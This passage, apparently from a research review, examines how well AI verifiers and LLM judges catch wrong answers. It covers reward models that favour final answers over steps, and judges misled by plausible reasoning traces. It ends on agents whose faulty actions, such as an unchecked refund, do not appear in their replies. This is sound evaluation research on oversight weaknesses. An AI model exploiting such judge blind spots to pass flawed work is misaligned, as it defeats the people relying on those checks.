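Training raises S(T) for right solutions and lowers it for wrong ones, where it also raises the probability assigned to the labelled first mistake. In the bakery example, that probability is 0.98 × 0.70, or about 0.69, because step 1 must be right and step 2 wrong. Scores built this way mean the same thing for every question, which matters if one threshold is used for all of them.

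### Writing a critique before scoring

A generative verifier writes a critique of the solution and then a verdict. For the bakery problem, it might write that step 2 gives the number of rolls sold as the number left, and then "incorrect". The score can be the probability the verifier assigns to the word "correct" as its verdict, or the share of several sampled critiques that accept the solution. If one critique in five accepts it, the second method gives a score of 0.2.

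Recent process reward models also reason at length about each solution. Zhang and colleagues give R-PRM and GenPRM as examples, and object that such models are complicated to train and take a lot of compute to run.

A generative verifier can work out the problem itself, so hiding the solution should reduce its accuracy less than it would for a verifier that has to output a number immediately.

### Picking the best sample is not the same as catching errors

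Most studies of reward models report best-of-N accuracy rather than how many wrong answers the verifier flags. The generator writes N solutions to each problem, the verifier scores them, and the accuracy is the share of problems for which the top-scoring solution has the right answer.

Best-of-n accuracy is an indirect measure of error detection. For example, a verifier might score the right and wrong solutions 0.95 and 0.90 on one problem, and 0.60 and 0.55 on another. Its best-of-2 accuracy is perfect. But a verifier that has to accept or reject single answers needs a threshold, and no threshold accepts both right answers and rejects both wrong ones. A threshold of 0.575 rejects only one of the wrong answers, and a threshold high enough to reject the other would also reject the right answer that scored 0.60. The AUROC over the four solutions is 0.75.

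Best-of-N can also make a verifier look worse than it is. With hundreds of samples, the verifier fails a problem if it gives a single wrong solution the highest score, even if it ranks nearly all the others correctly.

Reward models are usually compared with majority voting, which picks the most common final answer among the N samples. Voting ignores the steps, so it serves as the answer-only verifier in these tests, but it is an imperfect substitute because it differs from a reward model in two other ways. It uses all N answers together, while a reward model scores each solution separately. It also requires no training, while the reward model is trained on thousands of labelled solutions.

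### Grade-school problems, 2021 and 2022

Cobbe and colleagues introduced the GSM8K problems. Their procedure was as follows:

1. They fine-tuned a generator from the GPT-3 family on the training problems for two epochs (passes through the data).
2. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled them by final answer.
3. They trained a separate verifier on these solutions for one epoch.
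4. At test time they sampled 100 solutions to each new problem and returned the one with the highest score.

On the full training set, a generator with 6 billion parameters and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned generator with 175 billion parameters that answered once. Adding the verifier improved accuracy about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. Accuracy rose with more samples up to about 400 per problem, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the drop to wrong solutions that the verifier happened to score highly.

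The study gives mixed evidence on how carefully the verifier read the steps. Each training problem comes with 100 solutions, so a verifier can do well in training by memorizing each problem's correct answer and ignoring the steps. Cobbe and colleagues believe this is why verifiers didn't help with small training sets. Having the verifier make a prediction after every token, instead of only at the end, worked better in the long run. They suggest that this pushed the verifier to judge the reasoning throughout. But a verifier that predicted only at the end nearly caught up once they added dropout, a standard guard against memorization.

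A small verifier paired with a large generator did much better than a large verifier paired with a small generator. Cobbe and colleagues take this as a sign that the verifier often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" rather than checking the solution thoroughly. But in one of their examples, the verifier gave a low score to a solution with a right answer and a faulty explanation. They picked that example by hand, so it shows only that the verifier sometimes reacts to the steps.

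Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of labels on the same dataset, using a generator with 70 billion parameters. They sampled 96 solutions per problem and used the verifier's scores as weights in a vote. The chosen answer is the one with the largest total score:

chosen answer = the answer f with the largest sum of scores over all samples that end in f

Suppose six of ten samples give the answer 60 with an average score of 0.2, and four give 30 with an average score of 0.7. The total scores are 1.2 for 60 and 2.8 for 30, so the method picks 30, while majority voting would pick 60. Majority voting is the same calculation with every weight equal to 1, so comparing the two methods on the same samples isolates the effect of the weights.

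| Weights | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|
| All equal (majority vote) | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The outcome reward model removed about a third of the errors left by majority voting. For 2022 models on easy problems, that is a fair estimate of how much a trained verifier that reads the full solution improves on majority voting. Some of the gain may not come from reading the steps, because a verifier trained on only the question and the answer could also weight the votes.

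Step labels added little beyond that, but this was not a strong test of them, because the process reward model started from the outcome reward model's parameters and learned from only 1,560 labelled solutions. The last column is based on 200 problems per method, and the annotators disagreed so much that the ranges for the two reward models overlap almost completely.

Uesato and colleagues also checked what the outcome reward model had learned. Over 913 hand-labelled steps, its predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Part of this gap arises because some solutions start well and then go wrong. The outcome label for the first step of such a solution is "incorrect", which a model that has read only that step can't know. However, Uesato and colleagues report similar results for the final step alone,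 where this explanation doesn't apply.

They suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally. If so, the outcome reward model was using the reasoning. They warn that this may hold only in domains like mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. It also depends, they note, on how hard it is for the model to get the answer without the reasoning.

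One result in the study comes close to measuring error detection. Uesato and colleagues let the system decline to answer when the score of its chosen solution was low. Without this option, 14.1% of its answers were wrong. When it declined 30% of the questions, 2.7% of the remaining answers were wrong, so the number of wrong answers given per 100 questions fell from 14.1 to about 1.9. The system withheld roughly 87% of its wrong answers and 21% of its right ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.83. When it declined half the questions, it withheld about 95% of its wrong answers and 43% of its right ones.

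Those are good figures for 2022, but it is unclear how much the trace contributed. The score may work partly by identifying hard questions. The study also doesn't report how well the system would have done by declining questions on which the 96 answers disagreed.

### Competition problems, 2023

Lightman and colleagues moved to the harder MATH dataset and collected far more step labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They mostly chose solutions that the current verifier rated highly but that had a wrong final answer, because each of these had to contain a mistake the verifier had missed. Both reward models started from GPT-4 before its chat training.

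The test covered 500 problems, with up to 1,860 samples each. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting. The process reward model did much better than both, and its lead grew with the number of samples.

However, the outcome reward model had learned from ten times as many solutions as the process reward model, and these were drawn without selection. So Lightman and colleagues ran a second experiment with smaller models, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. They trained three verifiers on the same solutions. The first got a label for each step, the second got one label for whether the large model accepted every step, and the third got one label for whether the final answer was right. The first verifier performed best, followed by the second and then the third. The third did worse than the second because some solutions reach the right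 answer through bad reasoning, and checking only the final answer marks these as correct.

This is good evidence for step labels. It tells us nothing about access to the steps, since all three verifiers read the same text.

The comparison with majority voting is more relevant, and it gives less support for reading the solution than one might expect. Lightman and colleagues also tested the large models on recent exams, using 100 samples per question.

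| Exam | Majority vote | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus (45 questions) | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry (60) | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics (45) | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (84) | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

On the three Advanced Placement exams, a verifier that read every solution did worse than choosing the most common final answer. It did better only on the AMC, a mathematics competition where most of the generator's answers were wrong. This makes sense because a verifier can improve on the most common answer only when that answer is wrong. Otherwise, it risks replacing a right answer with a persuasive wrong solution. Each exam has fewer than 100 questions, so the individual gaps are uncertain.

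Process reward models also miss errors that are visible in the solution. In one published example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The verifier accepted a step that counts one favorable outcome per color, 5 out of 30, which led to an answer of 1/6. But Bob's bag holds two balls of the color Alice moved, and he can return either one, so the correct count is 10 and the answer is 1/3.

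Lightman and colleagues think a difference in scale explains the apparent conflict with the 2022 result. In their experiments, a few step labels work about as well as many outcome labels, and step labelling does better when there are many step labels.

### The missing comparison

To measure how much reading the solution helps a verifier, one would train two copies on the same samples, one with the question and full solution and the other with only the question and final answer. None of the studies in this section included the answer-only copy, and Damani and colleagues did not include it either.

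In the 2021 study by Cobbe and colleagues, the verifier always saw the full solution. The study also reports that accuracy dropped from 20.6% to 5.2% when a generator with 6 billion parameters was trained to write the final answer directly, without intermediate steps. That drop measures the effect on the generator, so it doesn't show how well a verifier would work without the reasoning.

The figure is still a useful hint about what the missing test would have found at the time. A verifier of that size that couldn't write out its working would have had to judge answers to problems it could almost never solve that way. The hint doesn't apply to today's models, which can solve many more problems without writing anything down, or to generative verifiers, which can write before they judge.

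### Do process reward models judge the process?

Zhang and colleagues more recently compared verifiers that share a base model, training pipeline and training data. The data come from Math-Shepherd, a collection of solutions whose steps were labeled automatically. The table shows best-of-N accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 8 and 128 samples. GSM-Plus is a set of altered GSM8K problems.

| Choice made by | GSM-Plus, 8 | GSM-Plus, 128 | MATH-500, 8 | MATH-500, 128 |
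|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.3% | 64.2% | 46.2% | 44.8% |
| Outcome reward model | 66.8% | 65.7% | 51.6% | 49.2% |
| Standard process reward model | 67.6% | 66.7% | 54.2% | 54.6% |
| Their conditional model | 67.8% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 56.6% |
| A perfect verifier | 79.2% | 85.5% | 73.8% | 90.2% |

Verifiers that read the solution score 4 to 12 points higher than counting answers on the competition problems and at most 4.5 points higher on the easier ones. All of these verifiers score far below the last row. With 128 samples, at least one answer was right for 90.2% of the MATH-500 problems, but the best verifier here still chose a wrong answer for about a third of all the problems.

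Automatic step labels, like outcome labels, usually depend on whether final answers are correct. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step is labeled by how often those completions reach the right answer. If a completion of the bakery trace corrects the error in step 2 and reaches the right answer, 30, it counts in favor of step 2 even though that step is wrong.

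Alibaba's Qwen team criticized this method in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), finding that it produced worse verifiers than labels from human annotators or from a language model asked to judge each step. They also found that, for many existing process reward models, a large share of the lowest scores fell on the final step, which states the answer. The team concluded that these models had shifted from judging the process to judging the outcome.

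They blame best-of-N testing for some of the drift. The test scores a verifier on whether the solution it picks has the right final answer, and a generator sometimes reaches the right answer through a bad step. A verifier can therefore score higher by accepting such solutions than by rejecting them, so developers who tune for best-of-N accuracy favor verifiers that tolerate bad reasoning.

If a process reward model reacts mainly to the final answer, as this finding suggests, it may use the trace much less than its design implies and might lose little when the trace is hidden. But a low score on the last step can also reflect the earlier steps, since the model has read all of them by then.

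### Finding the first error

The Qwen team had already built ProcessBench (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test that doesn't depend on best-of-N. It has 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, many at competition level. Human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or marked the whole solution as correct. The verifier has to identify the first wrong step or report that there isn't one.

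The score combines accuracy on the flawed solutions with accuracy on the correct ones, using the harmonic mean. A verifier that finds the right step in 60% of flawed solutions and clears 90% of correct ones gets

2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.72.

Zheng and colleagues found that the process reward models of the time did poorly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. General language models prompted to critique each step did better than these reward models.

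A good score on ProcessBench shows that a verifier can follow an argument and find where it goes wrong, which no answer-only verifier can do. The score is weaker evidence that the verifier catches wrong answers, for two reasons. A verifier that correctly detects a mistake but places it at step 3 when the experts chose step 2 gets no credit, although it would have rejected the answer. Also, some flawed solutions have right answers, so flagging them counts as a success on ProcessBench but as a false alarm in a test of answers. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics study, the two sets of labels often differed on the first faulty step, which limits how much an exact match can mean.

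### Flagging wrong answers directly

In *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training*, He, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025) used a reward model for a task much closer to error detection. They wanted to identify, without using the reference answers, which questions a small model gets wrong. A process reward model with 8 billion parameters scored each step of the small model's solutions to MATH problems. They flagged a solution if the last step or the average scored 0.85 or less, or if any earlier step scored 0.7 or less.

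He and colleagues report an F1 of 0.80 for this method and 0.68 for an outcome reward model. F1 here is the harmonic mean of error recall and precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong), so it isn't the same quantity as the ProcessBench score. Both figures come from the same reward model reading the same kind of solution, so the gap doesn't measure the value of seeing the reasoning. For the first figure, they used the model's step scores. For the second, they loaded it as an outcome reward model and used a single score, which it hadn't been trained to produce.

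The published results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct imply that about 47% of its answers were wrong. If both F1 figures refer to these answers, the other measures can be calculated.

| Method | Precision | Error recall | F1 | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step scores with thresholds | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Same model, single score | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
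| Flag every answer | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

An F1 of 0.68 is only slightly better than the 0.64 that flagging everything would give. The step scores do much better, with an F1 of 0.80. The rule about earlier steps wasn't needed for this result, because thresholds on the last step and the average alone gave the same F1.

F1 is similarly misleading in the tests on harder questions. For the 2025 AIME, He and colleagues report 86.7% accuracy, 86.7% precision and 100% recall, which is possible only if the verifier flagged every answer. The F1 is 92.9% because the generator got 86.7% of the questions wrong, and balanced accuracy is only 0.5. On AMC23, a set of easier competition problems, the published figures are consistent with the verifier flagging 20 of 21 wrong answers and 2 of 19 right ones. That is an excellent result, but on only 40 questions.

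To save computing time, He and colleagues tried sampling five solutions per question and flagging the question if no two answers agreed. This check, which doesn't use the steps, classified 79.8% of questions correctly, compared with 78.0% for the process reward model. Flagging questions whose solutions averaged 800 words or more classified 74.2% correctly.

On this test, a count of five final answers did as well as a trained verifier that read the reasoning, though it needed five solutions instead of one. The generator was also small and wrong about half the time, and its mistakes probably varied a lot between attempts, which is the best case for counting.

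### Checking equations by program

A trace-reading verifier can do some of its work without a language model. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) extract equations from a trace as the generator writes it and check them with a computer algebra program. If an equation has variables, the program substitutes sample values and compares the two sides. A check takes about 25 milliseconds. When an equation fails, the system deletes everything the generator wrote after it, adds a short note that the line is wrong, and lets the generator continue.

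The experiment ran three open models on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, five times each. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. Almost all the improvement came from solutions in which the program had found a bad equation, and this kind of repair is possible only with the trace.

The method is much weaker at detecting wrong answers. The program found a bad equation in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on which of the three models wrote them, but also in many right ones. It flagged at least 53% of Qwen3-30B's answers, though only 37.6% were wrong. Even if it caught 72% of that model's errors, it must also have flagged over 40% of the right answers, so its balanced accuracy for that model was at most about 0.65.

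The program can raise false alarms because it checks each equation without its context. It may reject an equation that holds only under the problem's assumptions. A generator can also write a false equation and correct it a few lines later, as in many of the physics traces with right answers.

The misses have a simpler cause. Elimelech and colleagues point out that a local check doesn't show whether a solution answers the question. The bakery solution contains three calculations: 15 × 12 = 180, two thirds of 180 is 120, and half of 120 is 60. All three are correct, so the program would not flag an answer of 60.

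## Language-model judges shown the same answers with and without reasoning

The work on trained verifiers lacks an answer-only comparison. This comparison is much easier to run with a prompted judge, because the same model can judge each answer with and without its reasoning. Tu and colleagues did this with ten judges on factual and mathematical questions. Two later studies used judges that look at images or check the work of software agents.

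### Ten judges and four datasets

Tu and colleagues took 500 questions from each of four datasets: Natural Questions (factual questions that people typed into a search engine), HotpotQA, GSM8K and MATH-500. DeepSeek-V3.1 and three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters generated the answers. All four also judged answers, along with two Llama 3.1 models, two GLM-4 models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another model labelled the answers by comparing them with the known correct answers.

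One prompt contained the question, the answer, and an instruction to reply with only "certain" if the judge was sure the answer was correct, or "uncertain" if not. The other prompt added the trace and a sentence explaining which part was the reasoning. "Uncertain" counted as a rejection.

Without the trace, the judge had very little to read. Asked when Toyota first came to the United States, Qwen3-8B answered "1958", but the recorded answer is 1957. Its trace includes a remark that some sources give 1957, which might make a careful judge suspicious. Asked who the girl is in Green Day's "21 Guns", the model answered "Amanda Kessel" instead of Lisa Stelly. That trace has the song on the wrong album and then contains a consistent story about a fan in the video. Tu and colleagues think such traces mislead weak judges because everything after the early error fits together.

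### Recalculating the results

The study reports "overconfidence", which is wrong answers accepted, and "conservativeness", which is right answers rejected. Both are percentages of all answers, so they depend on how often the generator was right. They can be converted as follows:

error recall = 1 − overconfidence / (100 − generator's accuracy)

false-alarm rate = conservativeness / generator's accuracy

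On Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B got 116 of the 500 questions right (23.2%) and 384 wrong. Without the trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 110 wrong answers (22.0% of 500) and rejected 11 right ones (2.2%), giving an error recall of 274/384 = 0.71 and a false-alarm rate of 11/116 = 0.09. With the trace, it accepted 29 wrong answers and rejected 51 right ones, so error recall rose to 0.92 and the false-alarm rate to 0.44.

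With the reasoning trace, Claude's agreement with the truth rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.74. The two measures moved in opposite directions because most of the answers were wrong, so rejecting more answers tends to raise agreement. The trace led Claude to reject 81 more wrong answers, but also 40 more right ones. Someone who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers might accept that.

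The table gives the same recalculation for all ten judges, with Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions.

| Judge | Error recall, trace hidden | Shown | False-alarm rate, trace hidden | Shown | Balanced accuracy, trace hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
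| Llama3-8B | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| GLM4-32B | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| GLM4-Z1-32B | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

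Seven judges caught fewer wrong answers when shown the reasoning trace, some of them far fewer. The three that Tu and colleagues class as strong caught at least as many wrong answers with the trace as without it, but they also rejected more right answers. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 improved in balanced accuracy, by about 0.03.

Tu and colleagues also tracked how individual verdicts changed. Qwen3-8B switched from rejecting a wrong answer to accepting it in 34.0% of all cases, or about 44% of the wrong answers. Claude did so in 0.6% of all cases, and switched from accepting a wrong answer to rejecting it in 16.6%.

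All nine judges with usable figures for Qwen3-8B's HotpotQA answers had lower balanced accuracy when they saw the reasoning trace. DeepSeek's fell from 0.73 to 0.62. With the trace, it caught 93% of the wrong answers, up from 84%, but it also rejected 68% of the right ones, up from 38%.

On GSM8K, all ten judges judged more answers correctly when they saw the reasoning, but none caught more of the wrong answers. The most extreme case was the Qwen3-8B judge described earlier, which caught 60% of wrong answers without the reasoning and 13% with it. Balanced accuracy fell for seven of the ten judges, though these figures are imprecise because there were only 30 wrong answers.

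### Traces from a stronger generator

With DeepSeek-V3.1's answers to Natural Questions, the trace harmed every judge tested. DeepSeek got 46.4% of the questions right.

| Judge | Agreement, trace hidden | Shown | Error recall, trace hidden | Shown | Balanced accuracy, trace hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 50.6% | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.8% | 49.0% | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
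| Llama3-8B | 77.8% | 47.0% | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 51.6% | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 80.4% | 49.0% | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.0% | 55.8% | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.57 |

GPT-4o flagged 83% of the wrong answers when it saw only the answer and 13% when it also saw the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's traces look plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong.

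The generator's strength may matter, but it doesn't explain the pattern on its own. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 23.2% for Qwen3-8B to 35.6% for Qwen3-32B, yet showing GPT-4o the trace lowered its balanced accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.02 for each of the three Qwen3 generators. When DeepSeek was the generator, the drop was 0.34.

The judges also did surprisingly well on DeepSeek's answers without the trace. Llama3-8B had a balanced accuracy of 0.79 on these answers, compared with 0.56 on Qwen3-8B's. Something in DeepSeek's wrong answers, or in how the experiment presented them, apparently made them easy to spot, and this accounts for part of the large drop.

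Claude did benefit from DeepSeek's traces on GSM8K, mainly because they helped it recognize right answers. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.81. Without the trace, it rejected 204 of the 478 right answers, probably because it had to judge a bare number without doing any written arithmetic. With the trace, it rejected only 56, but it caught 16 of the 22 wrong answers, down from 19.

### Competition mathematics

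For MATH-500, Tu and colleagues made a set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers from Qwen3-8B. Because the set is balanced, agreement equals balanced accuracy. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge | Wrong answers flagged (of 70), trace hidden | Shown | Right answers flagged (of 70), trace hidden | Shown | Agreement, trace hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
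| Qwen3-8B | 33 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 67.9% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 46 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 80.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama3-8B | 18 | 21 | 14 | 2 | 52.9% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 58.6% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 64 | 5 | 8 | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 32 | 2 | 15 | 63.6% | 62.1% |

The two Qwen3 judges lost most of their ability to catch errors. Llama3-8B improved by almost 11 points, but mostly by accepting more right answers. Claude caught 11 more errors and raised 13 more false alarms.

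GPT-4o's fall from 95.7% to 90.0% is a difference of eight verdicts, and it doesn't appear in the full set of 500 answers. On that set, GPT-4o caught 70 of the 76 wrong answers without the trace and 69 with it, while its false alarms fell from 60 to 49. Its balanced accuracy was about 0.89 without the trace and 0.90 with it.

Llama3-8B's improvement is also doubtful. On the full set, it caught 51 of 76 wrong answers with the trace. If the 70 wrong answers in the balanced set come from those 76, it should have caught at least 45 of them, not 21. Its four published percentages with the trace are identical to Claude's without it, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

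### How far to trust these figures

One simple check on each row is that agreement should equal 100 minus overconfidence minus conservativeness. Every row in the three tables above passes, apart from rounding. Several of the other Claude rows fail:

- **HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B's answers.** The row gives overconfidence of 49.6% and conservativeness of 6.0% without the trace, which implies 44.4% agreement, but the published figure is 84.6%. The overconfidence figures and acceptance rates match those of Llama3-8B exactly, so they were probably copied by mistake. This is why only nine judges were usable on that dataset.
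- **HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B's answers.** The overconfidence figures of 0.4% and 1.4% look swapped.
- **Natural Questions, Qwen3-14B's answers.** Overconfidence of 10.0% with the trace should probably be 1.0%.
- **Full MATH-500.** The agreement figures look swapped. The rest of the row implies that agreement fell from 89.4% to 77.8% with the trace, whereas the published figures show it rising from 77.8% to 89.4%.

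DeepSeek's GSM8K row for Qwen3-8B's answers is also off by 0.2 to 0.4 points, which is too little to matter.

Claude's verdicts also varied a lot for reasons unrelated to the trace. On Natural Questions, with the trace hidden and supposedly the same prompt each time, it rejected 9% of Qwen3-8B's right answers, 64% of Qwen3-14B's, 71% of Qwen3-32B's and 8% of DeepSeek's. This spread is larger than the rise from 9% to 44% in the first table, so that result should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

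The judges ran at a temperature of 0.6, which allows some randomness, so a judge may change its verdict when it judges the same input again. Claude's GSM8K verdicts suggest that this happened often. After seeing the trace, Claude switched from accepting to rejecting right answers in 14% of all cases. Its conservativeness still fell by 4.4 points, so it must have switched from rejecting to accepting them in about 18%. Judging each answer twice under the same condition would show how many of these changes the trace caused.

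The prompt's wording also matters, because a judge that is 70% sure an answer is right should reply "uncertain", which counts as a rejection. The trace could therefore change the judge's confidence without changing how well it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. With numerical scores, Tu and colleagues could have compared AUROC with and without the trace.

### Judging one's own answers

A model might be especially lenient towards its own reasoning. To test this, Tu and colleagues had the Qwen3 models answer Natural Questions and immediately judge their own answers. They compared these verdicts with the ones the same model gave as a separate judge that could read the trace.

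| Model | Own answers accepted, judging itself | As a separate judge with the trace | As a separate judge without the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.4% | 61.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.5% | 70.9% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.5% | 83.9% | 85.1% |

Whether a model was judging its own answers made little difference for the two smaller models, but the largest was slightly stricter with its own. The leniency therefore seems to come from the text of the reasoning, not from knowing who wrote it. For Qwen3-32B, however, hiding the reasoning didn't reduce leniency.

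Showing the judge the trace reduced error recall much less here than in the main experiment. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers separately, its error recall fell from 0.58 without the trace to 0.51 with it, compared with a fall from 0.50 to 0.14 in the main experiment. Balanced accuracy here rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.68. Both experiments nominally used the same generator, judge and dataset, but Qwen3-8B got 36.6% of the questions right here and 23.2% in the main experiment, so the two samples clearly differ. The size of the effect seems to depend heavily on which questions and traces a study uses.

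A model that sees only its own answer can have almost nothing to judge it by. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B rate its final answers to 300 GSM8K problems on a scale from 0 to 100. Each rating used about eight tokens, too few to include any reasoning. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.02 with correctness, no better than random.

### Letting the judge reason first

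The judges in the main experiment had to reply immediately, but a judge's own reasoning can help a lot. On JudgeBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, results in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) imply that GPT-5.6 scored about 93% with reasoning and 84% without. That test didn't hide the generator's reasoning, but the scores suggest that a judge allowed to think could do much better without the trace than Tu and colleagues' judges did.

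In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a paired test that included language-model judges. GPT-5.4 mini wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for each of 180 questions about medical images, charts and other pictures, and 96 of the answers were wrong. Fourteen judges saw the image, the question and the answer, with or without the trace. They chose one of four labels from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", and either "incorrect" label counted as a rejection.

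The table shows six of the judges and the average over all 14. Balanced accuracy is a recalculation.

| Judge | Error recall, trace hidden | Shown | False-alarm rate, trace hidden | Shown | Balanced accuracy, trace hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
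| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Average of 14 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

On average, the judges caught fewer wrong answers and rejected fewer right ones. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna caught more wrong answers, but Luna caught fewer on a separate set of questions about locating objects.

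This study controlled for random changes in verdict better than Tu and colleagues did. When a judge had rated an answer shown without an explanation "definitely incorrect", it accepted the answer 36% to 39% of the time after a plausible explanation was added, but only 10% of the time after generic text that didn't support the answer was added. Random variation therefore explains only a small part of the effect.

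A short justification written after the answer lowered average error recall to 0.30, about as much as the trace did. This suggests the judges reacted mainly to text that supported the answer and got little extra information from the steps that led to it.

When Cai and colleagues let the judges reason before giving a verdict, explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers. Across this and three other rating methods, the increase was 0.08 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 in the main test. The increase was 0.20 to 0.23 when the judges saw the answer and explanation as one continuous response.

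When ten judges read deliberately persuasive explanations, telling them to answer the question themselves before judging increased their rejections of wrong answers by about 13%, though the benefit varied between judges. A judge that solves the problem badly may agree with the generator's mistake.

### A lower standard or worse judgment?

A judge can catch fewer errors because it sets a lower standard for accepting answers or because it has become worse at telling right from wrong. Cai and colleagues separate the two with signal detection theory. For a judge with error recall R and false-alarm rate F, they calculate

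d′ = z(R) − z(F)

c = [z(R) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means that the judge separates right and wrong answers better, and a lower c means that it accepts answers more readily.

If the judges' average rates are treated as those of a single judge, R is 0.424 and F is 0.233 without the trace, so d′ is 0.54 and c is −0.46. With the trace, R is 0.286 and F is 0.117, so d′ is 0.63 and c is −0.88. The trace makes this judge much more willing to accept answers but barely changes its ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Cai and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated the changes for each judge. On average, the trace lowered c by 0.45, and the small rise in d′ was well within the margin of error.

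The same calculation gives more mixed results for Tu and colleagues' data. For GPT-4o reading DeepSeek's traces on Natural Questions, d′ fell from 2.5 to 0.7, so the trace made it worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. For the Qwen3-8B judge on GSM8K, d′ rose from about 1.0 to 1.7 even though balanced accuracy fell, because the judge had mainly become more willing to accept answers. The 1.7 is very uncertain, however, because with the trace the judge flagged only four wrong answers and one right one.

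If the trace only changes how strict the judge is, the developer may be able to undo the harm by choosing a stricter threshold. But no threshold can recover the information GPT-4o lost when it was shown DeepSeek's traces.

### Agents whose actions don't appear in the answer

In mathematics, a judge could in principle work out everything relevant from the question and answer, but it can't do this for agents that use software tools, because the final reply may not mention what they did. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this with a simulated customer-support desk. A script handled requests correctly, and a program then changed one step at a time to create faults. For instance, the agent might give a refund without checking the customer's eligibility but still send exactly the same reply.

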